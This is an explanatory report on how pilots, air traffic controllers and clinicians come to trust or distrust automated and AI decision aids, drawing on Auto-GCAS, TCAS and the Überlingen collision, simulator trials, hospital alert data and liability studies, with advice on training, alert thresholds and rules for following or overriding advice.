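Koltai and colleagues studied 15 experimental test pilots who had flown an Air Force collision avoidance system before it entered service. *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) reports that these pilots came to trust the system mainly because it almost never took over when they thought it unnecessary. They had also seen it work reliably in flight tests, and it flew the manoeuvre they would have chosen themselves. Two arrows on the display also helped by moving towards each other as a pull-up approached, so the pilots could see it coming.

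People mattered as well as performance. The test pilots said they had trusted the system more before flying it because they thought highly of the engineers. They were also readier to trust a new technology if a fellow pilot presented it than if a manager or engineer did. Rumours did some damage. One was that Auto-GCAS didn't work, although none of the aircraft that had crashed had it on board. Some pilots even believed they had flown with Auto-GCAS when they had flown with a different system. (The military's love of acronyms probably didn't help.)

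Eleven of the pilots plotted their initial and latest trust in the system against how capable they thought it was. Most began with too little trust for the capability they saw and ended with only slightly less than it warranted. Koltai and colleagues call the remaining gap healthy scepticism, which test pilots learn in training.

The pilots judged the system's capability themselves, so the graph shows only that their trust matched their beliefs about the system, whether or not those beliefs were right. A pilot who greatly overestimated the system and trusted it accordingly would also have fallen on the graph's line. These pilots had also helped to develop the system, so they probably rated it more favourably than an average squadron would.

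Three of the 15 thought the system would change how pilots fly, and one said he felt more comfortable flying lower. The arrows were controversial for that reason. They helped pilots anticipate the pull-up, but a pilot could also use them to judge how close to the ground he could fly. So a feature that raises trust can make some decisions worse.

### Three years with ordinary squadrons

Researchers then spent three years surveying and interviewing F-16 pilots who used Auto-GCAS in normal service (Lyons, 2021, *Trust Research in AFRL*).

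| Year | Pilots surveyed | Pilots interviewed | Had experienced an activation | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 142 | 168 | About 10% | Very varied, moderate at best |
| 2 | 100 | 131 | About 20% | Moderate to high |
| 3 | 77 | 103 | About 34% | Very high |

In the first year, most pilots had never experienced an Auto-GCAS activation. Their trust was related to how well they thought the system performed, what benefit they saw in it and what they expected of automation in general. The technical explanations they received affected how they reacted to the system's early faults. In *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust*, Ho, Sadler and colleagues (2017) include the lives the system had already saved and pilots' tendency to blame its faults on hardware among the things that shaped trust that year. They were surprised that pilots said activations didn't harm the system's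 reputation.

Several of the first-year problems came from the organisation. Pilots knew little about the system and were often confused about it. Rules differed between units, and some units flew with the system switched off. Pilots in those units had no chance to learn from experience with it and could reasonably have taken the rule as a sign that their commanders doubted it.

The tipping point came in the second year with a cockpit video. In 2016 a foreign trainee with the Arizona Air National Guard passed out during a hard turn, and his F-16 accelerated towards the ground. AOPA's *Automation saves another pilot* describes the instructor shouting "Two–recover!" over the radio, more and more anxiously, with no response. Auto-GCAS pulled the aircraft up. The Air Force released the footage, and by the third year it had become "kind of legendary" among pilots, in Lyons's words.

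In the same period, instructors began having pilots use a related function that flies a similar recovery on request, so that they could get used to the manoeuvre without first coming close to a crash. By the third year the system was part of the standard curriculum. A new kind of unwanted activation had worried pilots in the second year, but by the third they understood it and knew that a fix was coming.

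Pilots were also working the arrows into training and operations for strafing (firing at ground targets from low altitude), a use the designers hadn't planned. This could make strafing safer or tempt pilots to fly lower. Either way, it conflicts with the designers' assumption that pilots would fly exactly as they had before.

The surveys can't show which of these changes raised trust most, because the video, the training, the fixes and the pilots' own experience all came within three years. The number of pilots surveyed also fell by almost half, and there was no comparison group. But the high trust in the third year was probably deserved, since Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 aircraft.

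An airline introducing a diversion assistant shouldn't expect the same success. Everybody can see what would have happened to an unconscious pilot without Auto-GCAS, but after a diversion assistant picks a good airport, nobody learns how the flight would have ended at another one, so the airline will seldom have a film to show. Pilots also found it easy to believe in the purpose of Auto-GCAS, since it saves their own lives. And Auto-GCAS has one job and one basic manoeuvre, whereas an assistant built with machine learning may behave differently after an update.

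Some of the methods should still work at an airline. The airline can explain the cause of each early fault, set the same rules at every base and have a respected pilot present the assistant. It can also copy the practice function by letting pilots ask the diversion assistant for advice on quiet flights when they don't need to divert.

### How controllers learn a tool's weak spots

Air traffic controllers have already learned to work with imperfect tools. Rob Procter and Mark Rouncefield observed controllers in two UK operations rooms, watched trainees in simulators and talked to 12 controllers for about an hour each. The tools included software that predicts when two aircraft will come too close. None of them were AI assistants, but the research is part of a project to develop AI agents that control traffic, and NATS, the UK's main air traffic provider, is a partner in it.

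In Procter and Rouncefield (2025), *Trustworthy AI*, one controller says that 90% of what a tool does is "spot on", but has learned to be careful with the rest: "I've been caught out here before." Procter and Rouncefield use the term "trust contours" for this knowledge of where a tool is more and less reliable. They conclude that an imperfect tool can be useful if controllers can recognise the situations where it is weak.

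Controllers learn some of this from each other. They work in watches, groups that share the same shifts, and pass on tips about the tools. *Trust & Air Traffic Control* (Procter and Rouncefield, 2026) reports that when controllers doubt a tool, they compare its output with that of other tools and draw on their understanding of how it works and on what colleagues have told them about unusual cases. Their training also forbids them to rely on tools alone when they make a decision.

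Trust between people follows a similar pattern. Controllers leave more unsaid with a colleague whose style they know well, and they take shortcuts that can get aircraft through faster and save fuel. They are more formal with someone new and spell out their intentions. They can still work safely with a newcomer because they trust the training and checks every controller has to pass. An AI assistant will also be a newcomer, so it would make sense for controllers to treat it formally at first. Whether they have grounds for basic trust in it depends on how thoroughly the organisation has tested it.

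Procter and Rouncefield show how controllers decide when to check, but the two papers don't compare controllers' beliefs about the tools with the tools' actual errors. Some of the tips could be wrong. One controller says that different watches use the same tool in different ways. Those ways can't all be equally good in every respect. An air traffic provider could collect the tips from each watch and test them against its logs. For example, if one watch believes the tool is unreliable for slow climbs but the logs show nothing unusual there, its controllers are wasting time on those checks. Tips that prove correct can go into everyone's training.

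Crews can catch errors by comparing tools only if the tools fail independently. Two displays that use the same faulty wind forecast will agree and both be wrong. Trainers should therefore tell crews which data their tools share.

### Better trust scores and better decisions

A trial can test whether pilots trust an assistant or whether they decide better with it, and the two results may differ. *Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust* (Scielzo and Lin, 2025) measured both in a study for CAE, which sells training. In an F-16 simulator, 14 military pilots and 14 people with little or no flying experience directed four drones against enemy air defences. For each of five signals per mission, the system estimated how likely it was to be a real target rather than a decoy. The experimenters chose when those estimates would be misleading. Participants rated their trust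 from 1 to 5 throughout.

Average trust was 3.82 in the missions where the advice was good or started well, and 2.37 where it was bad or started badly. Scielzo and Lin conclude that the first few recommendations anchored trust and that later changes within a mission made no significant difference. The design doesn't quite prove this, because the missions differed in how many recommendations were right as well as in their order. Three of the five were right in the mission that started well, and only two in the one that started badly. The paper's text also doesn't match its table on which mission had which pattern. Any anchoring was also short-lived, since participants began each new mission afresh.

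Operators should be careful with demonstrations. If a supplier opens with ten easy cases, crews may come away trusting the assistant too much, even after seeing it fail twice at the end.

The link between trust and performance was weak. Trust ratings during the missions had no significant relationship with how accurately participants told targets from decoys. Scores on a longer questionnaire after each mission did correlate with accuracy (0.41). But good advice raises trust and helps people identify targets, so trust and accuracy could rise together even if trust did not improve accuracy.

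At DLR, Ternus (2026) compared two versions of a pilot advisory system in *Designing for Appropriate Trust in AI-Based Pilot Assistance*. One version showed more about how it worked, which didn't necessarily raise pilots' trust but helped them assess whether their trust was appropriate. In an earlier master's thesis on the same system, *User-Centered Design of an Intelligent Pilot Advisory System for Non-Emergency Scenarios*, pilots who received more explanation didn't find the system significantly more trustworthy, but in the second session they were more likely to feel that they had enough information to trust it adequately.

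Explanations that don't raise trust scores can still be worth paying for if they help pilots reject bad advice. Feeling well informed doesn't prove that pilots can do this, so a trial should count how often pilots with each version accept wrong recommendations.

Some trials directly measure what pilots decide. In the European SafeTeam project, several airline pilots used an assistant that monitors whether the aircraft is steady enough to land. SafeTeam's *Human machine collaboration in Drones Risk Assessment* reports a safety benefit, especially in how well pilots followed the rules on when to break off a landing. An airline should value that result regardless of whether the pilots' trust scores changed.

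In the JARVIS trial in autumn 2025, 21 airline pilots flew three situations in a simulator, each once with the assistant and once without. The assistant followed air traffic control instructions on the ground, supported decisions in the cruise and helped to prepare the landing. DLR (2025) recorded where the pilots looked, what they decided, their workload and their awareness of the situation, and then asked about their trust. DLR was still evaluating the data when it described the trial that November.

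One question DLR set out to answer was how much pilots need to know about the AI to trust it sufficiently. Answering that requires comparing at least two versions of the assistant that explain different amounts, as in Ternus's study, not just flights with and without the same assistant. DLR also says the results will show how far the assistant could support a pilot flying alone. Pilots who know this and oppose reduced crews have a reason to rate a useful assistant poorly.

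In another JARVIS trial, ENAC (2025), the French civil aviation university, had air traffic controllers separate traffic with their ordinary tools, with an assistant based on expert judgement, and with an AI version that reflects controllers' own preferences. Controllers may well like the AI version, since people tend to like advice that resembles what they would have done themselves. Researchers should therefore look separately at cases in which the controllers' usual preference is a poor choice.

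Stanford University and the US Air Force Test Pilot School have tested an AI copilot in a Learjet, where 24 student test pilots flew with and without it, FlightGlobal reports. The researchers tested rare and cascading failures only in the simulator because they were too dangerous to try in the air. Stanford University (2026) said in January that they were still analysing the results. Keeping dangerous failures in the simulator makes sense for airlines too, but pilots who have seen an assistant only on flights where nothing went wrong have learned very little about its errors.

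### Measuring whether trust is calibrated

To measure calibration, an operator needs cases where it knows whether the advice was right. It can then count how often crews accept good advice and how often they accept bad advice. In an invented example, an assistant makes 200 recommendations, 180 right and 20 wrong, and three crews each see all of them.

| | Crew A | Crew B | Crew C |
|---|---|---|---|
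| Right advice accepted (of 180) | 178 | 162 | 162 |
| Wrong advice accepted (of 20) | 12 | 3 | 18 |
| Correct decisions (of 200) | 186 | 179 | 164 |
| Cost if following bad advice costs 10 and refusing good advice costs 1 | 122 | 48 | 198 |

Crew A makes the most correct decisions, 178 acceptances and 8 refusals, but it also follows bad advice 12 times and refuses good advice twice. Crew B follows bad advice only 3 times but refuses good advice 18 times. With 10 penalty points for following bad advice and 1 for refusing good advice, A gets 122 points and B gets 48. A ratio of ten to one is plausible because refusing good advice might mean a few lost minutes or a second-best airport, while following bad advice could mean arriving at a closed runway short of fuel. B does better than A at any ratio above about 1.8.

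Crew C accepts 90% of the assistant's recommendations but cannot tell which are good. Because its acceptance rate equals the assistant's accuracy, anyone who measured calibration by comparing those two figures would rate the crew as perfectly calibrated, yet it has the worst result of the three. Crew B is good because it accepts 90% of the right advice and only 15% of the wrong advice, whereas C accepts 90% of both.

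B's caution makes it refuse more good recommendations as the assistant improves. If only 20 recommendations in 1,000 are wrong, and the crews accept the same shares of good and bad advice as before, B refuses 98 good recommendations and A only about 11. The totals are then almost equal, at 128 for B and 131 for A. Management therefore has to know roughly how often the assistant will be wrong in service. It also has to agree with crews before the trial how many times worse it is to accept a bad recommendation than to refuse a good one, because if it chooses that ratio afterwards, it can make either crew come out ahead.

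A realistic trial will also contain too few errors. If an assistant is wrong 2% of the time and each pilot makes six decisions with it, about 89% of pilots will see no errors during the trial. The operator has to plant errors and pool results from many pilots. Planted errors make the assistant look worse than it is, so the trainer should tell pilots the true error rate at the end of the session.

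The errors also need to be realistic. No crew would accept a recommendation to land a large jet on a grass strip. Errors from the assistant's own test record are better, particularly ones that fooled its testers.

### Should an operator try to raise trust at all?

ECA and IFALPA object to treating trust as a goal because they want it to follow from certification and understanding. On this view, an airline that has to campaign for trust is either compensating for a system that pilots don't yet have good reason to trust or asking them to stop questioning it.

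EASA's 2024 guidance largely answers this objection. It focuses mainly on trustworthiness, a quality of the system and its development that the applicant must support with evidence. It also requires explanations that users can understand. A survey showing that pilots like the product would not meet those requirements.

Crews can trust even a trustworthy assistant too little or too much. Certification can establish that an assistant is reliable enough for a defined use, but pilots can't use it to judge whether a particular recommendation is bad. Promoting a good system can also be justified. The video that changed opinions of Auto-GCAS was a kind of advertisement, and if more squadrons had left the system switched off because pilots disliked the idea, some of the 13 pilots it saved would probably be dead.

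The video was also true, though, and pilots could hear about the system's faults as well. The associations are right about the target. If managers have to get 80% of pilots to say they trust the assistant by June, they have a reason to keep its failures quiet. An operator should instead aim for pilots to reject more of the bad advice without rejecting much more of the good, and accept whatever level of trust results. Managers would then have a reason to show pilots the failures.

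### Four steps for training

Procter and Rouncefield recommend that controllers learn an AI agent's strengths and limits and keep controlling traffic themselves. The programme below builds on that advice and on the trials. The evidence for it is indirect because those studies didn't compare training programmes, so an operator should check its results with the measurements described above.

The first step is to show pilots a few of the assistant's ordinary successes, then several real errors, each with its cause. If pilots know that an error occurred because the runway database was a day old, for example, they know when to expect the same problem again. The Auto-GCAS pilots' experience also suggests that faults harm trust less when people understand them. Seeing the errors might put crews off for a while, as some managers will fear, but crews will discover them anyway, and it is much better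 that they do so in a simulator.

Next, crews should practice predicting when the assistant will be wrong. The trainer shows a case without the assistant's answer and asks how likely the assistant is to be right. After 40 or 50 cases, the trainer can compare the predictions with the results. For instance, if pilots were 95% sure the assistant would be right in 40 cases and it was right in only 30, they trust it too much in cases of that kind. This is harder work than watching a presentation, but it shows each pilot where they misjudge the assistant, and it costs little because it doesn't need a full simulator.

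Crews also have to practise without the assistant, or they gradually lose the ability to judge its advice and to manage when it breaks down. UK controllers must already spend at least 14 hours a month controlling traffic to stay qualified, but Procter and Rouncefield warn that their skills could fade if they only supervise an AI agent. Hours spent watching an assistant shouldn't count as practice. The operator should include some timed decisions in its baseline before introducing the assistant.

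The last step is to repeat the training after updates, because even an update that makes an assistant more accurate can leave crews' knowledge of it out of date. Suppose a new version corrects 14 of the 20 errors in the earlier example but gets 4 cases wrong that the old version got right. It would make 10 errors in 200, raising its accuracy from 90% to 95%. Crews who learned the old weak spots would keep checking 14 cases that no longer need it and might miss the 4 new errors. Before each release, the operator should run both versions on the same stored cases and give crews the ones where the advice changed. A short briefing is enough for a few changes, but if there are dozens, crews need to repeat the prediction exercise.

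### Signs that the training hasn't worked

The clearest sign that crews haven't learned how far to trust an assistant is that they accept wrong advice about as often as right advice. Whether both rates are high or low, the crews are reacting to the assistant in general rather than to the particular recommendation.

A simpler test is to ask pilots for two situations in which they would check the assistant's advice with extra care. If most can't name any, or name ones that the last update fixed, the training has shaped their opinion of the assistant without teaching them much about it. If answers differ sharply between bases, that suggests crews are learning from local stories, and someone should check which stories are true.

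The time crews spend checking is also informative, but only alongside the results. A fall from 90 seconds to 20 may mean that pilots have learned where to look, but if they also miss more of the planted errors, they are checking less carefully.

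## Setting alert thresholds and the rules for following or overriding advice

Crews often ignore warnings even from systems that work well, because hazards are rare and most alerts are therefore false. Suppose an airline flies 10,000 approaches, of which 10 are hazardous (the numbers are invented). An assistant alerts on 95% of the hazardous approaches and 2% of the others. That makes about 9.5 correct alerts and 200 false ones, so only about 1 alert in 22 is correct. A pilot is more likely than not to get at least a dozen false alerts before the first correct one.

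If the assistant gave false alerts on only 0.1% of safe approaches, there would be about 10 false alerts, and about half of all alerts would be correct. The two versions would look almost the same in a brochure, since one stays silent on 98% of safe approaches and the other on 99.9%. A trial could also hide the difference if half the test cases were hazardous, because even the worse version's alerts would then be correct 98% of the time. An operator should therefore ask the supplier how many false alerts to expect for each real one at the hazard rate in its own operation.

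### What a higher threshold costs

An assistant typically gives each situation a risk score and alerts the crew when the score passes a threshold. Raising the threshold removes false alerts but also some correct ones. To get false alerts down to 0.1% and still catch 95% of hazards, the supplier would need better data or a better model.

The table continues the example with three thresholds and a guess at how often pilots would act on a correct alert, given how many false ones they had seen.

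| Threshold | Hazards that trigger an alert (of 10) | False alerts | Alerts that are right | Correct alerts pilots act on | Hazards pilots act on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 9.5 | 200 | 1 in 22 | 50% | 4.8 |
| Medium | 8.5 | 50 | 1 in 7 | 80% | 6.8 |
| High | 7.0 | 10 | 2 in 5 | 95% | 6.7 |

The low threshold detects the most hazards but gives the worst result. An engineer could still have a sound reason to choose it. If missing a hazard is 100 times as bad as breaking off a landing needlessly, an alert is worthwhile whenever the chance of a hazard is above 1 in 101, so alerts can be worthwhile even if almost all of them are false. But this calculation assumes that pilots act on every alert, so the operator should measure how often they do before accepting the supplier's setting.

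The table leaves out hazards that pilots notice without an alert. How many they notice depends on how far they rely on the assistant's silence. With the high threshold, three hazards in ten produce no alert. If pilots know this and spot half of the three themselves, they act on about eight of the ten. If they still assume that silence means safety, they act on fewer than seven. An airline that raises the threshold has to tell its pilots, or they will keep relying on the assistant as they did when it missed almost nothing.

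An operator can also use two thresholds, as TCAS, the collision warning system on airliners, does. Above 20,000 feet, it alerts the crew to another aircraft when the two are about 48 seconds from their closest point. Pilots should then look for the traffic but not manoeuvre. At 35 seconds, it tells them to climb, descend or otherwise adjust their vertical speed. A false early warning takes only a few seconds of the crew's attention, so designers can accept many more of them.

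### Removing alerts that nobody needs

A nuisance alert is one the crew judges unnecessary, whether or not the system worked as designed. Operators can remove many of these without changing the alert threshold. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes several in hospitals. One reminds doctors admitting a patient to check which medicines the patient takes at home, but it also appears when an outpatient clinician opens the record. Showing it only to the admitting doctor would remove the unnecessary alerts and keep the useful ones.

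Sometimes the whole alert system has to be redesigned. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* describes a large academic hospital where clinicians received an average of 48 alerts per admission, 92% of them clinically insignificant. The hospital withdrew the system and brought it back with 75% fewer alerts. That would be 12 per admission, about 4 of them clinically significant if the redesign kept all the significant ones.

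Overrides can show which alerts to remove. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers 2,361 alerts about painkillers that some patients break down slowly because of their genes. Clinicians accepted 63% of the alerts, and the rate was about the same in 2024 as in 2020, so clinicians don't seem to have tired of them. But they overrode 60% when the patient had taken such a drug before, and only about 4% otherwise. They may have reasoned that a patient who had tolerated the drug once would tolerate it again. If pharmacists agree with that reasoning, the hospital can drop the alert for those patients. Otherwise, the alert should explain why earlier use doesn't show that the drug is safe for them.

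### Three rules for responding

Crews also need to know what they must do when the assistant gives an alert or a recommendation. There are three basic rules.

| Rule | Where it fits | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Always follow | The crew has seconds, and can't check the advice in that time | The crew follows bad advice |
| Follow or give a reason | The advice is usually right, and the crew has time to consider it | Crews enter any reason that closes the window |
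| Advice only | The crew has time to check and often knows things the assistant doesn't | Crews ignore good advice |

One assistant may need more than one rule. For example, a ship's collision assistant could require an immediate response when another vessel is close but only offer advice when the vessel is an hour away. Management has to state the rules it chooses clearly in the manual and make sure they agree with the manuals of everyone else involved.

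### Überlingen and the duty to follow TCAS

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner flying from Moscow to Barcelona and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft were on crossing courses at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. According to *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*, an account by the US Federal Aviation Administration, the controller in Zurich was alone and moving between two workstations. He noticed the conflict late and told the Tupolev to descend.

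Seven seconds later, TCAS commanded the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. One of the Tupolev's pilots pointed out the command to climb, and another answered that the controller was guiding them down. The Tupolev kept descending, and so did the Boeing. The aircraft collided 36 seconds after the TCAS commands, and all 71 people on board died.

Investigators concluded that both crews had followed the procedures they were trained in. The Tupolev's manual described the controller's instructions as the most important tool and TCAS as an additional one, while the Boeing's manual required its crew to follow TCAS. These procedures conflicted, so following them didn't prevent the collision. TCAS coordinates the manoeuvres of two aircraft, so a crew that does the opposite of its command can make the other crew's correct response dangerous.

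The German investigators recommended that the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) require pilots to obey TCAS regardless of what a controller tells them, FlightGlobal reports. ICAO changed its rules in November 2003, according to MiGFlug's *Überlingen*. OPSGROUP, a flight operations network, explains that pilots may now disregard a TCAS command only if the aircraft faces a greater danger, such as terrain or a stall.

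Many pilots still don't follow the commands correctly. *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022) examined 1,176 commands using a year of radar recordings from western and central Europe. It measured compliance in two ways. The strict method compared the aircraft's vertical speed with the speed TCAS required. The more lenient one allowed for the pilot's reaction time and how quickly an airliner can change direction.

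| Response | After 8 seconds | After 12 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, strict method | 37.9% | 55.1% |
| Correct, lenient method | 55.0% | 53.7% |
| Right direction but too weak, lenient method | 31.4% | 28.4% |

The strict method can count a good response as a failure. Suppose an aircraft is climbing at 1,000 feet per minute when TCAS commands a descent. A pilot who reacts within five seconds and then manoeuvres as firmly as the designers expected will be descending at only about 450 feet per minute after eight seconds. The required rate is 1,500, or 1,200 with an allowance for measurement error.

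The method also affects the most alarming figure from this research. *TCAS Needs Your Help!*, a joint notice from the pilots' and controllers' federations (IFALPA and IFATCA), warns that 34% of aircraft manoeuvred in the opposite direction. That figure comes from an early edition of the research, which used only the strict method. With the lenient method, about 5% of responses to climb and descend commands were in the wrong direction. Michalski and Drozdowski think the strict method may overcount wrong-direction responses.

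Even so, the results are poor for a rule that has been in force since 2003. By either method, pilots responded correctly to no more than 33% of climb and descend commands. Airline pilots generally did better than military, cargo and business pilots. The study didn't examine why pilots responded incorrectly. They may have been startled, manoeuvred gently out of habit, or seen the other aircraft and thought the command unnecessary.

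Training seems to help pilots comply with collision-avoidance advisories. *Pilot compliance to TCAS resolution advisories* (Pritchett and Fleming, 2013) reports tests in which pilots fully complied in 68% of runs. A training programme was effective, while changes to the traffic display made no significant difference. Automating the response increased full compliance overall, but compliance fell sharply in climbs through the other aircraft's altitude.

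Airbus offers one function that helps crews follow the commands through the autopilot or flight director, and another that reduces the number of commands in congested airspace. Airlines can also compare their pilots' responses with those at other airlines on an IATA data platform, which applies the lenient method.

TCAS uses fixed rules rather than machine learning. An "always follow" rule suits it unusually well because it has one narrow task, pilots have only seconds to respond, and another crew depends on what they do. A diversion assistant has none of these features. Before requiring crews always to follow an AI assistant, an operator should show that the assistant's advice is better than the crew's own judgement in the time available, including when the two disagree.

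### How doctors respond under each rule

An eye, ear, nose and throat hospital in Shanghai has used all three rules at once. For some problems that its software flagged in prescriptions, doctors could ignore the alert. For others, they had to change the prescription or give a reason, and for the rest they had to change it. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 123,914 prescriptions flagged in 2024. The software applies written rules and doesn't use machine learning.

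| Rule | Prescriptions flagged | Not issued |
|---|---|---|
| Reminder only | 52,146 | 1.0% |
| Change it or give a reason | 68,341 | 54.2% |
| Change it | 3,427 | 96.9% |

These are records of what doctors did, and the differences between rules are very large. But the hospital didn't assign the rules at random. It may have kept the strictest rules for the clearest errors, so doctors might have changed more of those prescriptions under any rule. The type of problem certainly mattered, since doctors let through only 32% of prescriptions with a questionable dose or frequency but 98% of those flagged because the drug might not suit the diagnosis. Also, a prescription that the system stopped wasn't necessarily wrong.

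The "give a reason" rule depends on somebody reading the reasons. Doctors wrote a reason for 25,844 prescriptions, and 97% of those were issued. Pharmacists reviewed only 1,384 prescriptions. If a pharmacist was online but didn't respond within 30 seconds, the system issued the prescription anyway, so most doctors had little cause to expect anyone to question what they wrote.

More alerts didn't always mean more overrides. In April 2024, pharmacists changed the dosing rule for a nasal spray prescribed to children. Alerts about its dose rose from between two and four a month to 3,022 in May. Over the year, doctors did not issue 85% of the prescriptions with this alert. They may have accepted the alert so readily because it was specific and the dose was easy to correct.

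Elsewhere, override rates are often much higher. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* cites rates of 49% to 96% for drug interaction warnings, with a median of 87%. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* warns that overriding can become a habit, so that clinicians also dismiss the alerts that matter. But a high override rate alone doesn't show that clinicians are making mistakes, since a doctor who overrides 87% of alerts may be overriding too few if 92% of alerts are insignificant.

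For a diversion assistant, "advice only" is the sensible rule at first, because pilots will still be learning its weak spots. If its advice later proves better than theirs in a known type of case, the airline could ask them for a reason when they override it in those cases. Pilots may be dealing with a storm at the time, so one tap on a short list should be enough in flight, and they can add the details after landing. The airline should then reply to a sample of the reasons, so that pilots know somebody reads them.

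### Blame for following and blame for refusing

Whichever rule applies, crews can still be blamed either for following the advice or for refusing it, which is the double bind that Kirwan described. The pilot has to decide without knowing whether the advice is good, but people judge that decision after an accident, when they do know.

Kirwan adds in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Future Aviation Safety Culture* that a developer may insist the human was in charge, even if the assistant heavily influenced the decision. Certification could make this worse, since people may assume that any error involving an approved system must have been human. He recalls that after the first Boeing 737 Max crash, several pilots said publicly that the crew should have known what to do. People generally accepted that the design had to change only after a second crash.

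Clinicians worry about being blamed whether they follow AI advice or override it. In *Community Health Nurses’ Knowledge and Perceptions of AI in Canada*, 78% of 202 nurses were concerned about their responsibility if AI gave a wrong recommendation, and 74% if they dismissed a correct one. In *Evaluating accountability, transparency, and bias in AI-assisted healthcare decision-making*, a British study, a doctor who signs treatment orders wondered how much blame would fall on the developers if the AI's advice was wrong. A psychiatrist in *Healthcare Professionals’ Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan* said every decision made with AI feels "like standing on sand" without a clear law.

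Experiments with mock jurors suggest that rejecting an AI system's advice usually carries more legal risk than following it. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) gave 2,000 American adults one of four versions of a story in which an AI system recommends a standard or nonstandard dose of a cancer drug, the doctor accepts or rejects the advice, and the patient is harmed. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision.

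Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 for *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (2026). They added members of the German public and German doctors, because German courts rely heavily on medical experts. In the table, a higher score means less blame.

| Dose the doctor gave | AI's advice | US public, 2020 | US public, 2023 | German public | German doctors |
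|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Same dose | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard | Other dose | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Nonstandard | Same dose | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Nonstandard | Other dose | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

(The paper prints the 6.07 as 60.07, an obvious slip.)

Comparing doctors who gave the same dose shows how much disagreeing with the AI affected their ratings. Among Americans, disagreement lowered the rating by 1.22 points for either dose in 2020, but by only 0.42 in 2023. The two samples came from different survey companies, so attitudes may not have changed that much. In Germany the effect was less consistent, and in two of the four comparisons it could easily have been due to chance.

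Even giving the standard dose didn't fully protect American doctors who had rejected the AI's advice. But all but one of the average ratings were above the midpoint of 4, so participants tended to find the decision reasonable even though the patient was harmed.

Radiologists face a similar problem. In a study of more than 1,300 people, described in Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), participants considered radiologists more culpable for missing something that an AI system had found. AZmed, a supplier of radiology AI, reports that for a missed brain bleed, 73% of participants held the radiologist liable if the AI had found it, and 50% if the AI had missed it too.

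When participants learned that half of the AI's positive findings were false, the 73% fell to 49%. Penn State also reports that showing mock jurors the error rates reduced perceived liability. An operator that measures and publishes its false alerts may therefore protect its crews as well as inform them. A jury might judge a pilot who ignored an alert more leniently after hearing that 21 of 22 such alerts are false.

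These participants read short stories about doctors and, unlike real jurors, heard no competing experts. A pilot may also fear an employer or the licensing authority more than a jury. Still, the results give crews a reason to go along with an assistant when they doubt its advice.

ECA and IFALPA warn about this incentive. They argue that if a pilot and an AI system share authority, it may be unclear who is liable, and people may then choose whatever shifts liability away from themselves instead of what is best for the flight. Both groups want AI systems to offer only options, explain how they selected them and state how confident they are in each. The pilot would choose among the options or reject them all. This makes it clear who decides but doesn't remove the double bind, because anyone reading the log can still see when the pilot passed over the option with the highest confidence.

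### Extending just culture to both choices

In principle, just culture already protects a reasonable decision to follow or reject an assistant's advice, but an operator should state this explicitly. A possible clause is: "We will judge a decision to follow or reject the assistant's advice by what the crew knew at the time, not by how it turned out."

To apply the clause fairly, the operator can ask several colleagues with the same training what they would have done, without telling them the outcome. If two out of six would have made the same decision as the crew, it was hardly gross negligence. The colleagues should know only what the crew knew at the time, including the time pressure and any recent false alerts.

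The rule for following advice also affects who should be responsible for the result. If management orders crews always to follow the assistant, management should take responsibility when the advice is bad. If the advice is optional, crews shouldn't need to justify refusing it any more than accepting it. If an operator calls the advice optional but questions only the pilots who refuse it, pilots will soon notice that the rule in practice is "follow or give a reason".

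Kirwan wants the law to provide further protection. He argues that accountability requires a way to find out whether the AI made a mistake, what data it used, and how it weighed safety against other priorities. He also opposes legal exemptions for developers, which could shift liability to people with far fewer resources. A single airline can't make these changes, but it can refuse to sign a contract that makes its crews responsible for every error in the supplier's product.

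### Suspicion, workarounds and obedience on paper

Crews who think an assistant serves the company more than safety could openly refuse its advice, avoid the system, or obey only on paper. Suspicion plausibly leads to all three, but the evidence is indirect because the studies that recorded compliance didn't ask people what they thought the system was for. Pilots also often respond poorly to TCAS, which exists only to prevent collisions, so poor compliance doesn't necessarily come from suspicion.

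Surveys of intentions don't fill this gap. In *Why Nurses Intend to Override AI Alerts*, Clej, Fizedean and colleagues (2026) asked 239 nurses at a Romanian hospital what they would do in hypothetical situations. The strongest association was that nurses who were more tired of alerts said they would override more of them. Moral distress, which included feeling pressured to follow a recommendation against their own judgement, accounted for part of this association.

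About a third of the nurses belonged to a group that resisted AI advice. Perhaps surprisingly, this group also felt least safe speaking up in their teams. A badly run ward could cause both. But only 47 of the nurses had received formal training on the tools, and the researchers couldn't link the answers to the hospital's logs. That link matters because a nurse who expects to dismiss an alert may well act on it when a patient looks ill.

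It is easier to document how operators work around a system than why they do it. Michalski and Drozdowski note that pilots sometimes switch TCAS briefly to a mode that shows traffic but gives no commands, typically when landing beside an aircraft they can see. They do this to avoid unwanted commands, not because they doubt the purpose of TCAS.

The same study found the mode in use on 0.6% of flights, but this figure doesn't measure the workaround. It leaves out low altitudes and periods under five minutes, which is when pilots would be most likely to switch on purpose. Michalski and Drozdowski think most of the cases they counted were mistakes. (Auto-GCAS had a more official version of the problem, in units that flew with it switched off.)

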